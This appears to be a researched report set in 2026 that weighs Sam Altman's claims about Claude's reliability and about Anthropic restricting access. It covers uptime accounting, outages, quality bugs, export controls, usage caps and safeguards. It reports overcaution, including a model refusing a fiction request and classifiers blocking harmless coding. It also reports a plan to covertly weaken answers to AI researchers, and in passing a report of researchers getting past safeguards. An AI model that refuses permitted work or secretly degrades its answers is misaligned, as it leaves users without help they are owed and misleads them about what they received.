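Altman's July joke was about an advertisement, and a person can want AI development to slow down and still find the advertisement ridiculous. His later response is therefore not necessarily a retreat from the joke, even though one of the voices in the film had asked who would hit the brakes. The words "will do the same" refer to the evaluators, so they don't commit OpenAI to everything in Amodei's essay.

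His CNBC remark about too much negativity is harder to reconcile with his September reply. But in the CNBC answer he was talking mainly about harms that had not arrived yet, and he also welcomed government testing. He may have become more worried over the summer, or held both views all along. The September reply makes it hard to argue that he laughed at the film because he thought its subject was silly.

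Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two cheaper GPT-6 models (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). In early October Altman gave a string of interviews that *‘Having Their Say’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) called a "media blitz vs Anthropic". On 3 October he posted that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing religious force to AI models or surrendering their judgment to them, which he called a real safety issue. The post came after the New York Times reported that Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, had again been meeting religious leaders to discuss whether AI models could be conscious and how to give them morals.

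In November Amodei proposed legislation in a second part of his essay. He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposed a general pause. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, The Next Web reported.

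Amodei's plan relies on law, while Altman and Brockman's relies first on an agreement between companies, which would need a shared way to measure a model's ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

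## Whether Claude had become less reliable

Altman's reported complaint could have meant that Claude was offline more often or that its answers had got worse. Uptime, the share of time a service is working, measures the first, but there is no agreed measure of the second, known as quality degradation.

### How incidents become a percentage

Anthropic runs its public status page on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. When something breaks, Anthropic opens an incident and can mark each affected service as having degraded performance, a partial outage or a major outage. The choice of label matters a great deal, because of the formula in Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*:

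uptime = 1 − (major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes) ÷ total minutes in the period

Statuspage counts the full length of a major outage as downtime because it affects every user. A partial outage affects only some users, so Statuspage counts 30% of its length, and customers cannot change that percentage. Degraded performance doesn't count because Atlassian considers a slow service to be up.

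A fault on 26 July 2026 shows how much difference this makes. Anthropic's newly released Opus 5 model began returning errors that day. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Opus 5* (2026), the company started investigating at 09:17 UTC and closed the incident 87 minutes later, at 10:44. The incident affected claude.ai (the chatbot's website and apps), the API, Claude Code and two other products.

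Statuspage shows uptime over the past 90 days, or 129,600 minutes. The incident's effect on that figure depends on how Anthropic labeled it, which the notice does not specify. For a service with no other faults, a major outage would count as 87 minutes of downtime and leave uptime at 99.93%. A partial outage would count as only 26 minutes and leave it at 99.98%, while degraded performance would leave it at 100%. The 87 minutes are only a rough measure of how long users had trouble, since the errors may have begun before the first notice and a fix was in place ten minutes before the last one.

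This incident came thirteen days after Altman's joke about the film, so it cannot support anything he said about Claude in mid-July.

Companies keep these records themselves, and Statuspage lets them edit past downtime by hand. This has a legitimate use, since somebody may forget to close an incident for several days, and there is no sign that Anthropic has abused it. But the uptime percentage can also miss faults when nobody has edited it. On 10 July, two of Anthropic's older models returned errors between 13:00 and 15:15 UTC, and Anthropic logged this only after it was over. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5409* (2026), which copies the entry, lists a duration of under a minute and no severity, so the errors probably did not lower Claude's reported uptime.

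OpenAI's status page probably runs on software from a different company, incident.io, which uses a stricter rule. According to its documentation, *Status Pages*, the full length of a partial outage counts as downtime. A group of services, such as the dozen or more that make up ChatGPT, counts as up only while all of them are up. Degraded performance still counts as up. Under this rule, the Opus 5 incident would count as 87 minutes of downtime even as a partial outage, more than three times as much as on Anthropic's page.

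### Claude, ChatGPT and Codex compared

On 27 March, users of the forum Hacker News were discussing the fall in Claude's uptime to below 99% for the first quarter (timpera, 2026, *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026*). An Anthropic reliability engineer explained in the thread that the latest fault was a network problem in the company's cloud infrastructure, which had disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs Claude. Anthropic had fixed it by moving the work to healthy machines.

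The day before, OpenAI (2026) reported uptime since December of 99.91% for ChatGPT, 99.99% for its APIs and 100% for Codex. Over 90 days, 1% downtime is almost 22 hours, while ChatGPT's 0.09% is under two. For businesses that build on the API, Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put Claude's availability at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and called this substandard for enterprise use.

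Anthropic (2026) reported uptime of 98.82% for claude.ai on 10 June and 99.36% on 26 August. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* provides the best direct comparison, using figures taken from both companies' pages on 4 September. Its 90-day window opened in early June, so it covers most of June and all of July, but it also includes August, which neither company's figure separates out.

| 90 days to | claude.ai | ChatGPT | Claude Code | Codex | Claude API | OpenAI APIs |
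|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | – | 99.91% | – | 100% | – | 99.99% |
| Late April | – | – | – | – | 99.05% | – |
| 10 June | 98.82% | – | 99.02% | – | 99.17% | – |
| 26 August | 99.36% | – | 99.38% | – | 99.46% | – |
| 4 September | 99.40% | 99.64% | 99.44% | 100% | 99.50% | 99.94% |

Over the summer, claude.ai was down for about 13 hours and ChatGPT for about 8. The gap was wider for developers, with Claude's API down for nearly 11 hours and OpenAI's for a little over one. But claude.ai's downtime fell by about half between the June and September readings, while ChatGPT's rose to four times what it had been in March.

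These percentages probably overstate Claude's uptime relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic's page discounts partial outages and OpenAI's probably doesn't. A Hacker News commenter called kordlessagain had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, add up the outages on Anthropic's page from 26 March to 23 June, and posted the result in *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026). Codex found 43 hours and 15 minutes of partial outage and 6 hours and 47 minutes of major outage, and its arithmetic is right. Counting partial outages at 30% gives just under 20 hours of downtime and 99.09% uptime, while counting them in full gives 50 hours and 97.68%.

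If partial outages made up a similar share over the summer, claude.ai's 99.4% uptime would drop to about 98.5% under the stricter rule, or about 33 hours of downtime compared with ChatGPT's 8. The estimate is rough, but any correction for partial outages would make Claude's uptime look worse.

Codex had faults despite its perfect score. On 16 June it had a 48-minute fault, which OpenAI's *Users may experience issue with Codex Cloud tasks* (2026) classes as degraded performance. IsDown (2026), a service that tracks outages, lists another Codex error that day, with a message that the selected model was at capacity. On 3 September a fault lasting almost two hours affected four parts of Codex, and OpenAI still showed 100% the next day. OpenAI evidently did not count these faults as outages. If Anthropic calls faults outages more readily, some of the gap between the companies comes from labelling,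 though outsiders cannot tell how much.

Counting incidents is a worse method, because an incident can be a delay in billing data that doesn't affect the chatbot. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) records 31 OpenAI incidents in June and 35 in July. At least one was open for 58% of July, but ChatGPT was not down for that long. The same problem distorts the figures for Anthropic. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) lists the 19-day suspension of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June as the company's longest incident, though the models had not broken down.

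User complaints are at least independent of the companies. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises data from Downdetector, a website where people report outages, on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services. AI platforms had 6 days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude's bad spring was therefore part of a wider decline, as AI companies took on more users and more complicated work. Raw complaint counts are not a fair way to rank the products, though, because ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. On 3 September, when both had faults, ChatGPT drew more than 35,000 reports at its peak and Claude about 1,400.

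### The week of the film, and Sol's capacity trouble

Anyone who relied on Fable 5 in early July had good reason to be annoyed. On 6 July Anthropic was already investigating a fault when Fable 5 began returning errors too. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for some models* (2026) records another incident the next day, which mainly affected Fable 5 and lasted more than three hours. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #5238* (2026) reports that some models returned errors for nearly two hours on 8 July. The film came out on the 9th, and the fault in the older models occurred on the 10th.

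On 16 July, three days after Altman's joke, multiple Claude models had errors for about four hours. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that most of the errors occurred in the first hour and that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 recovered last.

OpenAI was having trouble as well. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4911* (2026) lists almost five hours of errors in ChatGPT's image generation on 7 July, and 58 minutes of errors when users tried to select a model on 9 July, the day Sol was released. The entry does not give a cause, so the timing may be a coincidence.

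The release did strain OpenAI's computers. On 14 July Altman wrote on X that Sol's growth was "insane" and that "it is possible there are some hiccups soon". International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says Demand For ChatGPT's New Sol Model is Surging* (2026) explains that the difficulty was in inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Every answer takes computing power, so a rush of users can use up a company's capacity even when nothing has broken. Altman credited OpenAI's engineers with "heroic work" to keep up, and mentioned no particular outage.

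Altman gave this warning the day after he mocked Anthropic's film and five days after he promoted OpenAI to businesses as dependable. It was candid and shows that OpenAI could not promise customers that they would avoid the same kind of problem, though it doesn't make complaints about Claude false. Errors then hit OpenAI's APIs, ChatGPT and Codex together on 25 July, which The Next Web (2026) reported as the company's fourth disruption in four days.

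### What happened in August and afterwards

Claude's faults in August drew more attention. The AI Downside's *Claude Keeps Going Down, and Anthropic's Own Status Page Says So* (2026) counted around twenty incidents in the first 24 days of the month and called Claude unusually unreliable. It also reported subscribers' complaints that failed requests had counted against their usage limits.

Anthropic's status page confirms the run of incidents. It lists fifteen from 12 to 26 August, although in one of them only the status page itself was unavailable. The fault on the night of 14 August lasted just over four hours. On 24 August, several models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, returned errors for almost three hours.

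August was not unusual for Claude, however. The page lists 27 incidents in the two weeks from 27 May to 9 June, nearly twice as many as in those fifteen days of August. Only one day in that earlier fortnight had no incidents, compared with five between 12 and 26 August and nine between 3 and 17 November (Anthropic, 2026). Incidents vary too much in length and severity for these counts to prove much, but they are consistent with the rise in claude.ai's uptime between June and September. Claude still had faults, including one on 13 November that disrupted claude.ai, the API and Claude Code for about two and a half hours.

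The August faults are therefore weak evidence that Altman was right, because they came after his remark and were probably less frequent than the faults before it.

### How answers can get worse while the service stays up

Training sets the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and they stay the same until the company changes them. But users reach the model through other software, and changes to that software can make the answers worse.

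One possibility is a fault in the software that runs the model across many chips. Another is a change in default settings, such as how long the model reasons before replying or what standing instructions it receives. A third is a change in the program around the model. Claude Code, for example, decides which parts of a long session the model sees at each step. A company could also save money by using less computation for each answer, for instance by cutting the reasoning short. Users tend to suspect this when a popular service seems to get worse. None of these changes requires a new model or would necessarily appear on a status page.

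Anthropic has admitted to two episodes of this kind. In the first, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It denied that it had been saving on computation, and said that it never makes Claude's answers worse to cope with heavy use.

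The second episode, in spring 2026, concerned Claude Code. On 14 April, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints. By then, users were accusing the company of a lack of transparency, and there was talk of a shortage of computing power. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three separate changes, which had affected Claude Code, the work assistant Cowork and a toolkit for building agents. Customers who used the API directly were unaffected. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

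Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, picked out one of the three. Claude writes out its reasoning as it works and can look back at it later in the session. On 26 March Anthropic released a change that cleared the older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour, so that the session would resume faster. Claude Code should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept losing track of its earlier reasoning, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive.

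InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each of the three changes affected a different portion of traffic on a different schedule. One person could see a serious decline while a colleague saw nothing wrong. This made the complaints look inconsistent and easier to dismiss, though Willison was right that real problems were behind them.

In both episodes, users noticed the decline before Anthropic explained it, which is a good reason to take such complaints seriously. But a model can also seem worse when it hasn't changed, because people start to notice its mistakes as they get used to it, or give it harder work than they did at first.

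Anthropic's denials are harder to assess than its admissions. A company has little to gain from inventing bugs, so Anthropic's account of what went wrong is fairly credible. But nobody outside the company can check its denial that it cuts computation when demand is high. In April it also made the broader promise that "We never intentionally degrade our models". That is hard to reconcile with its agreement in June to start telling users if it had downgraded a request over national security concerns. Anthropic might reply that limiting certain requests is different from degrading a model, but a user who gets the weaker answer may not care about the difference.

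A dispute in November involved similar wording. The developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude tried to "sabotage" machine learning research, and had built a tool to send such work to OpenAI's and Google's models instead. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, who denied that the company degraded answers about AI research "at serving time", but said that with Fable 5.2 "we limited some AI research skills in training". Fable 5.2 came out long after the film, so his statement isn't evidence of how Claude performed in July. It does suggest that Anthropic's assurances about quality need close reading, because a company can deliberately make a model weaker at a task during training without interfering with its answers afterwards.

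### Why benchmark runs may not settle it

The obvious way to test complaints about quality is to give a model the same tasks every day, with the same settings, and see whether its score falls. But if a model solves about 60 of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move its score by 10 points either way from one day to the next, enough to hide a fairly serious decline. With 1,000 tasks the swing shrinks to about 3 points either way, but the test costs ten times as much to run.

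The test also has to go through the product that people are complaining about. In spring 2026, a benchmark that called Claude through the API would have missed the faults, which were in Claude Code and its sister products. Even a benchmark run inside Claude Code could have missed the memory bug, because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and automated tests do not usually pause that long.

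A steady score in those months would therefore not have refuted the complaints. A clear and lasting fall would be much stronger evidence for them, provided the tester had not changed anything else.

### Where this left Claude in mid-July

Claude's 90-day uptime on 13 July, which would have covered the period from mid-April, was probably a little over 99%. The nearest figures before and after that date are kordlessagain's total for the period to 23 June, which comes to 99.09% under Anthropic's rule, and the 99.36% that Anthropic showed for claude.ai in late August.

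That would be an improvement on 10 June, and on late March, when Claude's uptime had dropped below 99%. Altman was probably wrong if he meant that Claude was down more often than in the spring, but probably right if he was comparing it with late 2025, before that drop. Fable 5 users who had just had three days of errors might have agreed with him in either case.

Altman would have had better evidence for saying that Claude was less reliable than ChatGPT. Claude had more downtime in both spring and summer, and the difference is larger if partial outages count as full ones.

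The case on quality is weaker. Claude Code had become worse in March and April, but almost three months before the film, Anthropic had fixed the faults it found. As of December, it does not appear to have reported a similar fault for July. Some users may still have been getting weaker answers because of Fable 5's safeguards, but that is a question about access.

On uptime, the charge of having *become* less reliable fits ChatGPT better than Claude. ChatGPT's uptime started much higher but fell between March and September, while Claude's was recovering.

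## Whether Anthropic was restricting access

On 13 July 2026, when Altman posted his joke about the film, Anthropic was restricting access to its models. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, subscribers could use Fable 5 only up to a cap, and Fable 5 would not answer some questions. But the US government had imposed the most drastic restriction, which had already ended for Fable 5's users. One of Anthropic's own limits was also looser than usual that week.

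### Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, the filters and rules that make a model refuse or limit its answers on dangerous subjects. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was given strong safeguards so that Anthropic could offer it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending software against attack. Anthropic said it limited access because Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which would make it valuable to criminals.

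MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went to organisations, including Apple, that already had Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. Robotwave's newsletter *AI Waves 13* says the 11 organisations reported in April had grown to roughly 200 after an expansion in May, but that figure is not Anthropic's.

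Altman had complained in April about companies keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and Glasswing fits that description. Its restrictions mattered less to ordinary users once Fable 5 was out. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic showing that in more than 95% of Fable sessions, no safeguard passed a request to a weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The restrictions most affected people working on security or biology, where the safeguards apply.

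### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Fortune (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, from using either model. Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

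Anthropic had cut off all users, including Americans. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic made the decision to switch the models off for everyone, but it is hard to see how else it could have complied that evening. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, advises other developers to consider whether they now need a way to check users' nationality.

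The government cited national security, but according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its letter gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but argued that a narrow finding did not justify recalling a widely used model. Applying that standard to every company, it said, would essentially stop new releases. This account comes from the restricted company, which had a strong incentive to play down the finding.

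Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous killing. *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted* (Caffier, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some Anthropic employees believed the administration was trying to damage their business. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Anthropic was not the only target, although a request to delay a release is much milder than an order to withdraw a model already in use.

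The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It came back first on Anthropic's own products, and customers who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

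The model returned with an extra safeguard and a cap on subscribers' use. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, assign technical staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for government research. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The government approved access for a set of American organisations on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

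### Usage limits on paid plans

Usage limits cap how much subscribers can use Claude in each five-hour period and each week. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it included the model in paid plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits on top of their subscriptions to use it, until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to include it again.

The government's order interrupted this plan after three days. When Fable 5 returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. Anthropic extended that deadline to 12 July, as *AI #176 Part 1* records, and then to 19 July. So subscribers had the model for about three weeks instead of the two first offered, though with the half-allowance limit for most of that time.

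Anthropic also raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% from 13 May to 19 July, according to its *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), but did not change the five-hour limits. So if Altman meant that Anthropic was tightening its usage limits, he was wrong about Claude Code's weekly limit on 13 July.

He would have had a better case if he had criticized Anthropic's plans. On that day, Anthropic still planned, as announced, to remove Fable 5 from every subscription six days later. Credits were expensive for heavy users, because Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* notes that this was twice the price of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated that credits would cost him closer to 100 times the price of his subscription than 10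 times.

Anthropic changed its mind on 18 July. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new terms. From 20 July, Fable 5 would be permanently included in the Max plans ($100 or $200 a month) and premium Team seats, again for up to half the weekly limit. People on the $20 Pro plan or standard Team seats would have to pay for it with credits, and got a one-time $100 credit to soften the change. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* shows the same division for Fable 5.2. The free version of Claude has never included any Fable model.

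Pro subscribers' access did narrow, a week after Altman's joke. Anthropic had told them from the start that the offer was temporary, but it moved the deadline twice in July, which left them unsure whether they would keep the model. Willison thought this uncertainty alone was sending users to OpenAI.

### Safeguards and false positives

Anthropic screens conversations with Fable 5 using classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers, mainly about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic blocks Fable 5's response, tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps data from customers' use of Fable for 30 days to help investigate misuse, and it admits that this requirement has drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

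Anthropic expected many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard wrongly blocks. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added on 1 July flagged harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging.

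So false positives were certainly happening on 13 July, but their frequency is uncertain. Anthropic's figure from the launch implies that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to the weaker model. Some of those fallbacks would have been justified, so the share of sessions with a false positive was lower still. But the figure predates the classifier Anthropic added in July. It is also an average over all users, and security specialists may trigger classifiers far more often than people who use Claude to write letters.

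People in the affected fields have complained. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* includes a complaint from a researcher who builds language models of genomes and "won't even try to talk to Fable". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy praised Fable 5 but found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He had recently joined Anthropic, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

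Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, made a broader complaint two days before Altman's joke. Grush, who writes fiction, had asked Claude's Sonnet 5 model to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. The model refused, even after Grush explained that the story was fiction, but complied when Grush tried the same prompts in a new conversation. This looks like inconsistency in the model itself rather than the effect of a Fable classifier. Grush suspected that Anthropic had made all its models more cautious to satisfy the government, but offered no evidence beyond the timing.

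In a poll attached to the article, 36% of respondents found Claude far too preachy and 14% had run into a problem once or twice, while 39% had had no trouble. Only 168 people voted, and they had chosen to read an article about Claude getting worse, so the percentages are very weak evidence about Claude's users in general. Still, the poll shows that Altman would not have been the first to complain.

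A better measure would be the share of flagged requests that turn out to be harmless, but Anthropic didn't give that figure when it brought Fable 5 back. It has since eased some restrictions. Its Opus 5 model, released later in July, hands over cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. With Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams doing legitimate security or life sciences work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

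### The dispute over AI research

The angriest argument about Fable 5 was about a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice. Anthropic disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card, the safety document it published with the model on 9 June. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic would limit how effective Claude's answers were when someone asked for help developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were designing AI chips and building systems to prepare training data and run training across many machines.

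With cybersecurity or biology requests, Fable 5's users could see that they had been passed to a weaker model. Here, by contrast, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would not know. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods Anthropic planned to use, which included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

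Anthropic gave two reasons. Recent models could now speed up the development of AI itself, which the company considered a risk. Its terms of service also already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard would hold back those most willing to break the rules. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* read this as mainly a worry about rivals, especially in China. Secrecy would help against rivals, since a competitor who doesn't know that the answers are weaker will keep relying on them.

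Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in "an under the table fashion" to the best models for his work. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he thought it showed Anthropic was "anti-science", and therefore also against progress and safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, increasing the imbalance of power.

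Lambert's objection to the secrecy seems right. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another tool, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may waste weeks on it or draw a false conclusion from a failed experiment. The small share of traffic affected is a weak defence, because the restriction was aimed at the people who were complaining.

Anthropic changed the policy the next day. In a statement to WIRED, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, it apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". From that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests on the other subjects already did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in an entry dated 11 June.

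Anthropic kept the limit itself, and critics disagreed about whether it should. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop it. Lambert wanted verified academics and nonprofit researchers to have access without the safeguard. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limit. Howard's point about power applies equally to the visible and hidden limits. Later in the year, Anthropic went further with Fable 5.2, limiting some of the model's AI research skills during training.

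AllMind's *Sam Altman, mid-fight with Elon Musk, is stirring the pot with Anthropic*, a brief summary of a news report, says Altman accused Anthropic of "quietly restricting access". The word "quietly" may be the summary's rather than Altman's. If Altman did use it, it describes Anthropic's plan of 9 June well, but Anthropic had abandoned that aspect of the plan a month before the film came out.

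### Blocked competitors and suspended accounts

Anthropic also limits who can be a customer. Altman complained in February that it blocked companies, and it bans using Claude to build competing models. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁卡尔, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says Anthropic does not offer its services in mainland China.

On 12 July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI told developers how to run GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code and promised to reset users' allowances if anyone blocked the method. The developer Alex Getman later tried it, and Anthropic suspended his account in August, citing only "suspicious signals". The case is well documented, but it cannot have prompted Altman's remark, which he made in July.

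*AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* (冬梅, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, later said that Anthropic does not ban people for using other companies' models in it, and that an automated account check had almost certainly caused the suspension. Anthropic restored the account. Getman had said from the start that he did not know whether his set-up had caused the suspension.

The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic was shutting out OpenAI's models. It shows that an automated check can suspend a legitimate customer without a useful explanation, and that customers may get their accounts back more easily if their complaints attract attention.

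### What was in force on 13 July

| Restriction | Who decided | Who was affected | Stated reason | Dates (2026) | In force on 13 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for selected organisations only | Anthropic, with US government approval after the June order | Everyone outside Project Glasswing | Danger of cyberattacks | From 9 June | Yes |
| Export-control order | US government for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone | All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | 12–30 June; Fable 5 back on 1 July | No |
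| Cap on Fable 5 in subscriptions | Anthropic | Paying subscribers | Computing capacity | From 1 July; Pro plan lost included access after 19 July | Yes, at half the weekly limit |
| Weekly limit in Claude Code | Anthropic | Subscribers who program | None given for the temporary rise | 50% higher from 13 May to 19 July | Yes, but looser than normal |
| Cybersecurity and biology safeguards | Anthropic, which worked with the government on the July addition | Users whose requests a classifier flags | Preventing misuse | From 9 June; stricter from 1 July | Yes |
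| Limit on AI research | Anthropic | Fewer than 0.1% of organisations, by its estimate | Risk from faster AI development; ban on building rival models | From 9 June; visible within days | Yes, visibly |
| Exclusion of competitors and some regions | Anthropic | Developers of rival models; mainland China | Terms of service for rival models | Before and after July | Yes |

It was true in general terms on 13 July that Anthropic was restricting access, but the claim that it was restricting access more than before is much harder to defend. Access was far better than in mid-June, when nobody could use Fable 5. However, Fable 5 had a new cap and a more sensitive safeguard that were not there in the first days after the launch, so its users had some reason to feel that they were getting less.

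It is unclear how many of them left. Willison, an informed observer, had the impression that OpenAI was winning users, and the rapid growth in Codex's users around 12 July is consistent with that. But people can start using Codex without giving up Claude, and Codex also had a new model to attract them.

The Huxiu article also cites a JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. In January, 18% of them used Claude Code at work and 3% used Codex. In a round that ran from May to July, 39% used Claude Code and 16% used Codex. Claude Code's lead grew from 15 to 23 percentage points, although Codex grew faster from its small base. Much of that round took place before Sol came out, so the survey can't rule out departures from Claude Code in July.

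Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, roughly 12 times that of a year earlier. If many customers left that summer, others more than made up for them. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so many $20 subscribers could leave without much effect on the total.

### OpenAI by the same standard

OpenAI had itself restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol until four days before Altman's joke, when it opened the model to everyone after the government's review. It did not disclose what it had changed in response to the review, so outsiders cannot compare its safeguards with Anthropic's.

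OpenAI was more generous than Anthropic with usage limits that week. On 12 July, OpenAI temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro subscribers. Altman could reasonably have pointed to this difference, but it didn't last.

On 29 September OpenAI cut its allowances. By an outside calculation in the Huxiu article, this reduced what a $200 Pro subscription bought from about $14,000 worth of use at API prices to about $7,000. On 5 October Sottiaux promised that every day for 28 days OpenAI would either ship a noticeable improvement or reset everybody's allowance. OpenAI reset allowances on 14 of those days. Towards the end it also doubled allowances on the more expensive plans, which may have undone much of the September cut for those subscribers.

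On 31 October OpenAI merged the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex and began counting all use in tokens. Some kinds of use on the ChatGPT website counted toward the allowance for the first time. Around 7 November OpenAI closed a large number of accounts without warning emails. According to 梁卡尔, these were mainly cheap subscriptions resold from countries such as the Philippines, and accounts that several people shared. Customers who paid full price for their own Pro plans mostly kept their accounts.

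| Restriction | Who decided | Who was affected | Stated reason | Dates (2026) | In force on 13 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 for vetted partners only | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Everyone else | Government review | Until 9 July | No |
| Safeguards on Sol | OpenAI, after talks with officials | Not disclosed | Problems that officials found | From release | Yes |
| Five-hour usage limit | OpenAI | Plus, Business and Pro subscribers | None given | Lifted temporarily on 12 July | No |
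| Smaller Codex allowance | OpenAI | Subscribers, including those on the $200 plan | None given | 29 September; larger again for some plans in late October | No |
| Single allowance counted in tokens | OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex users | None given | From 31 October | No |
| Account closures | OpenAI | Mainly resold and shared accounts | None given | Around 7 November | No |

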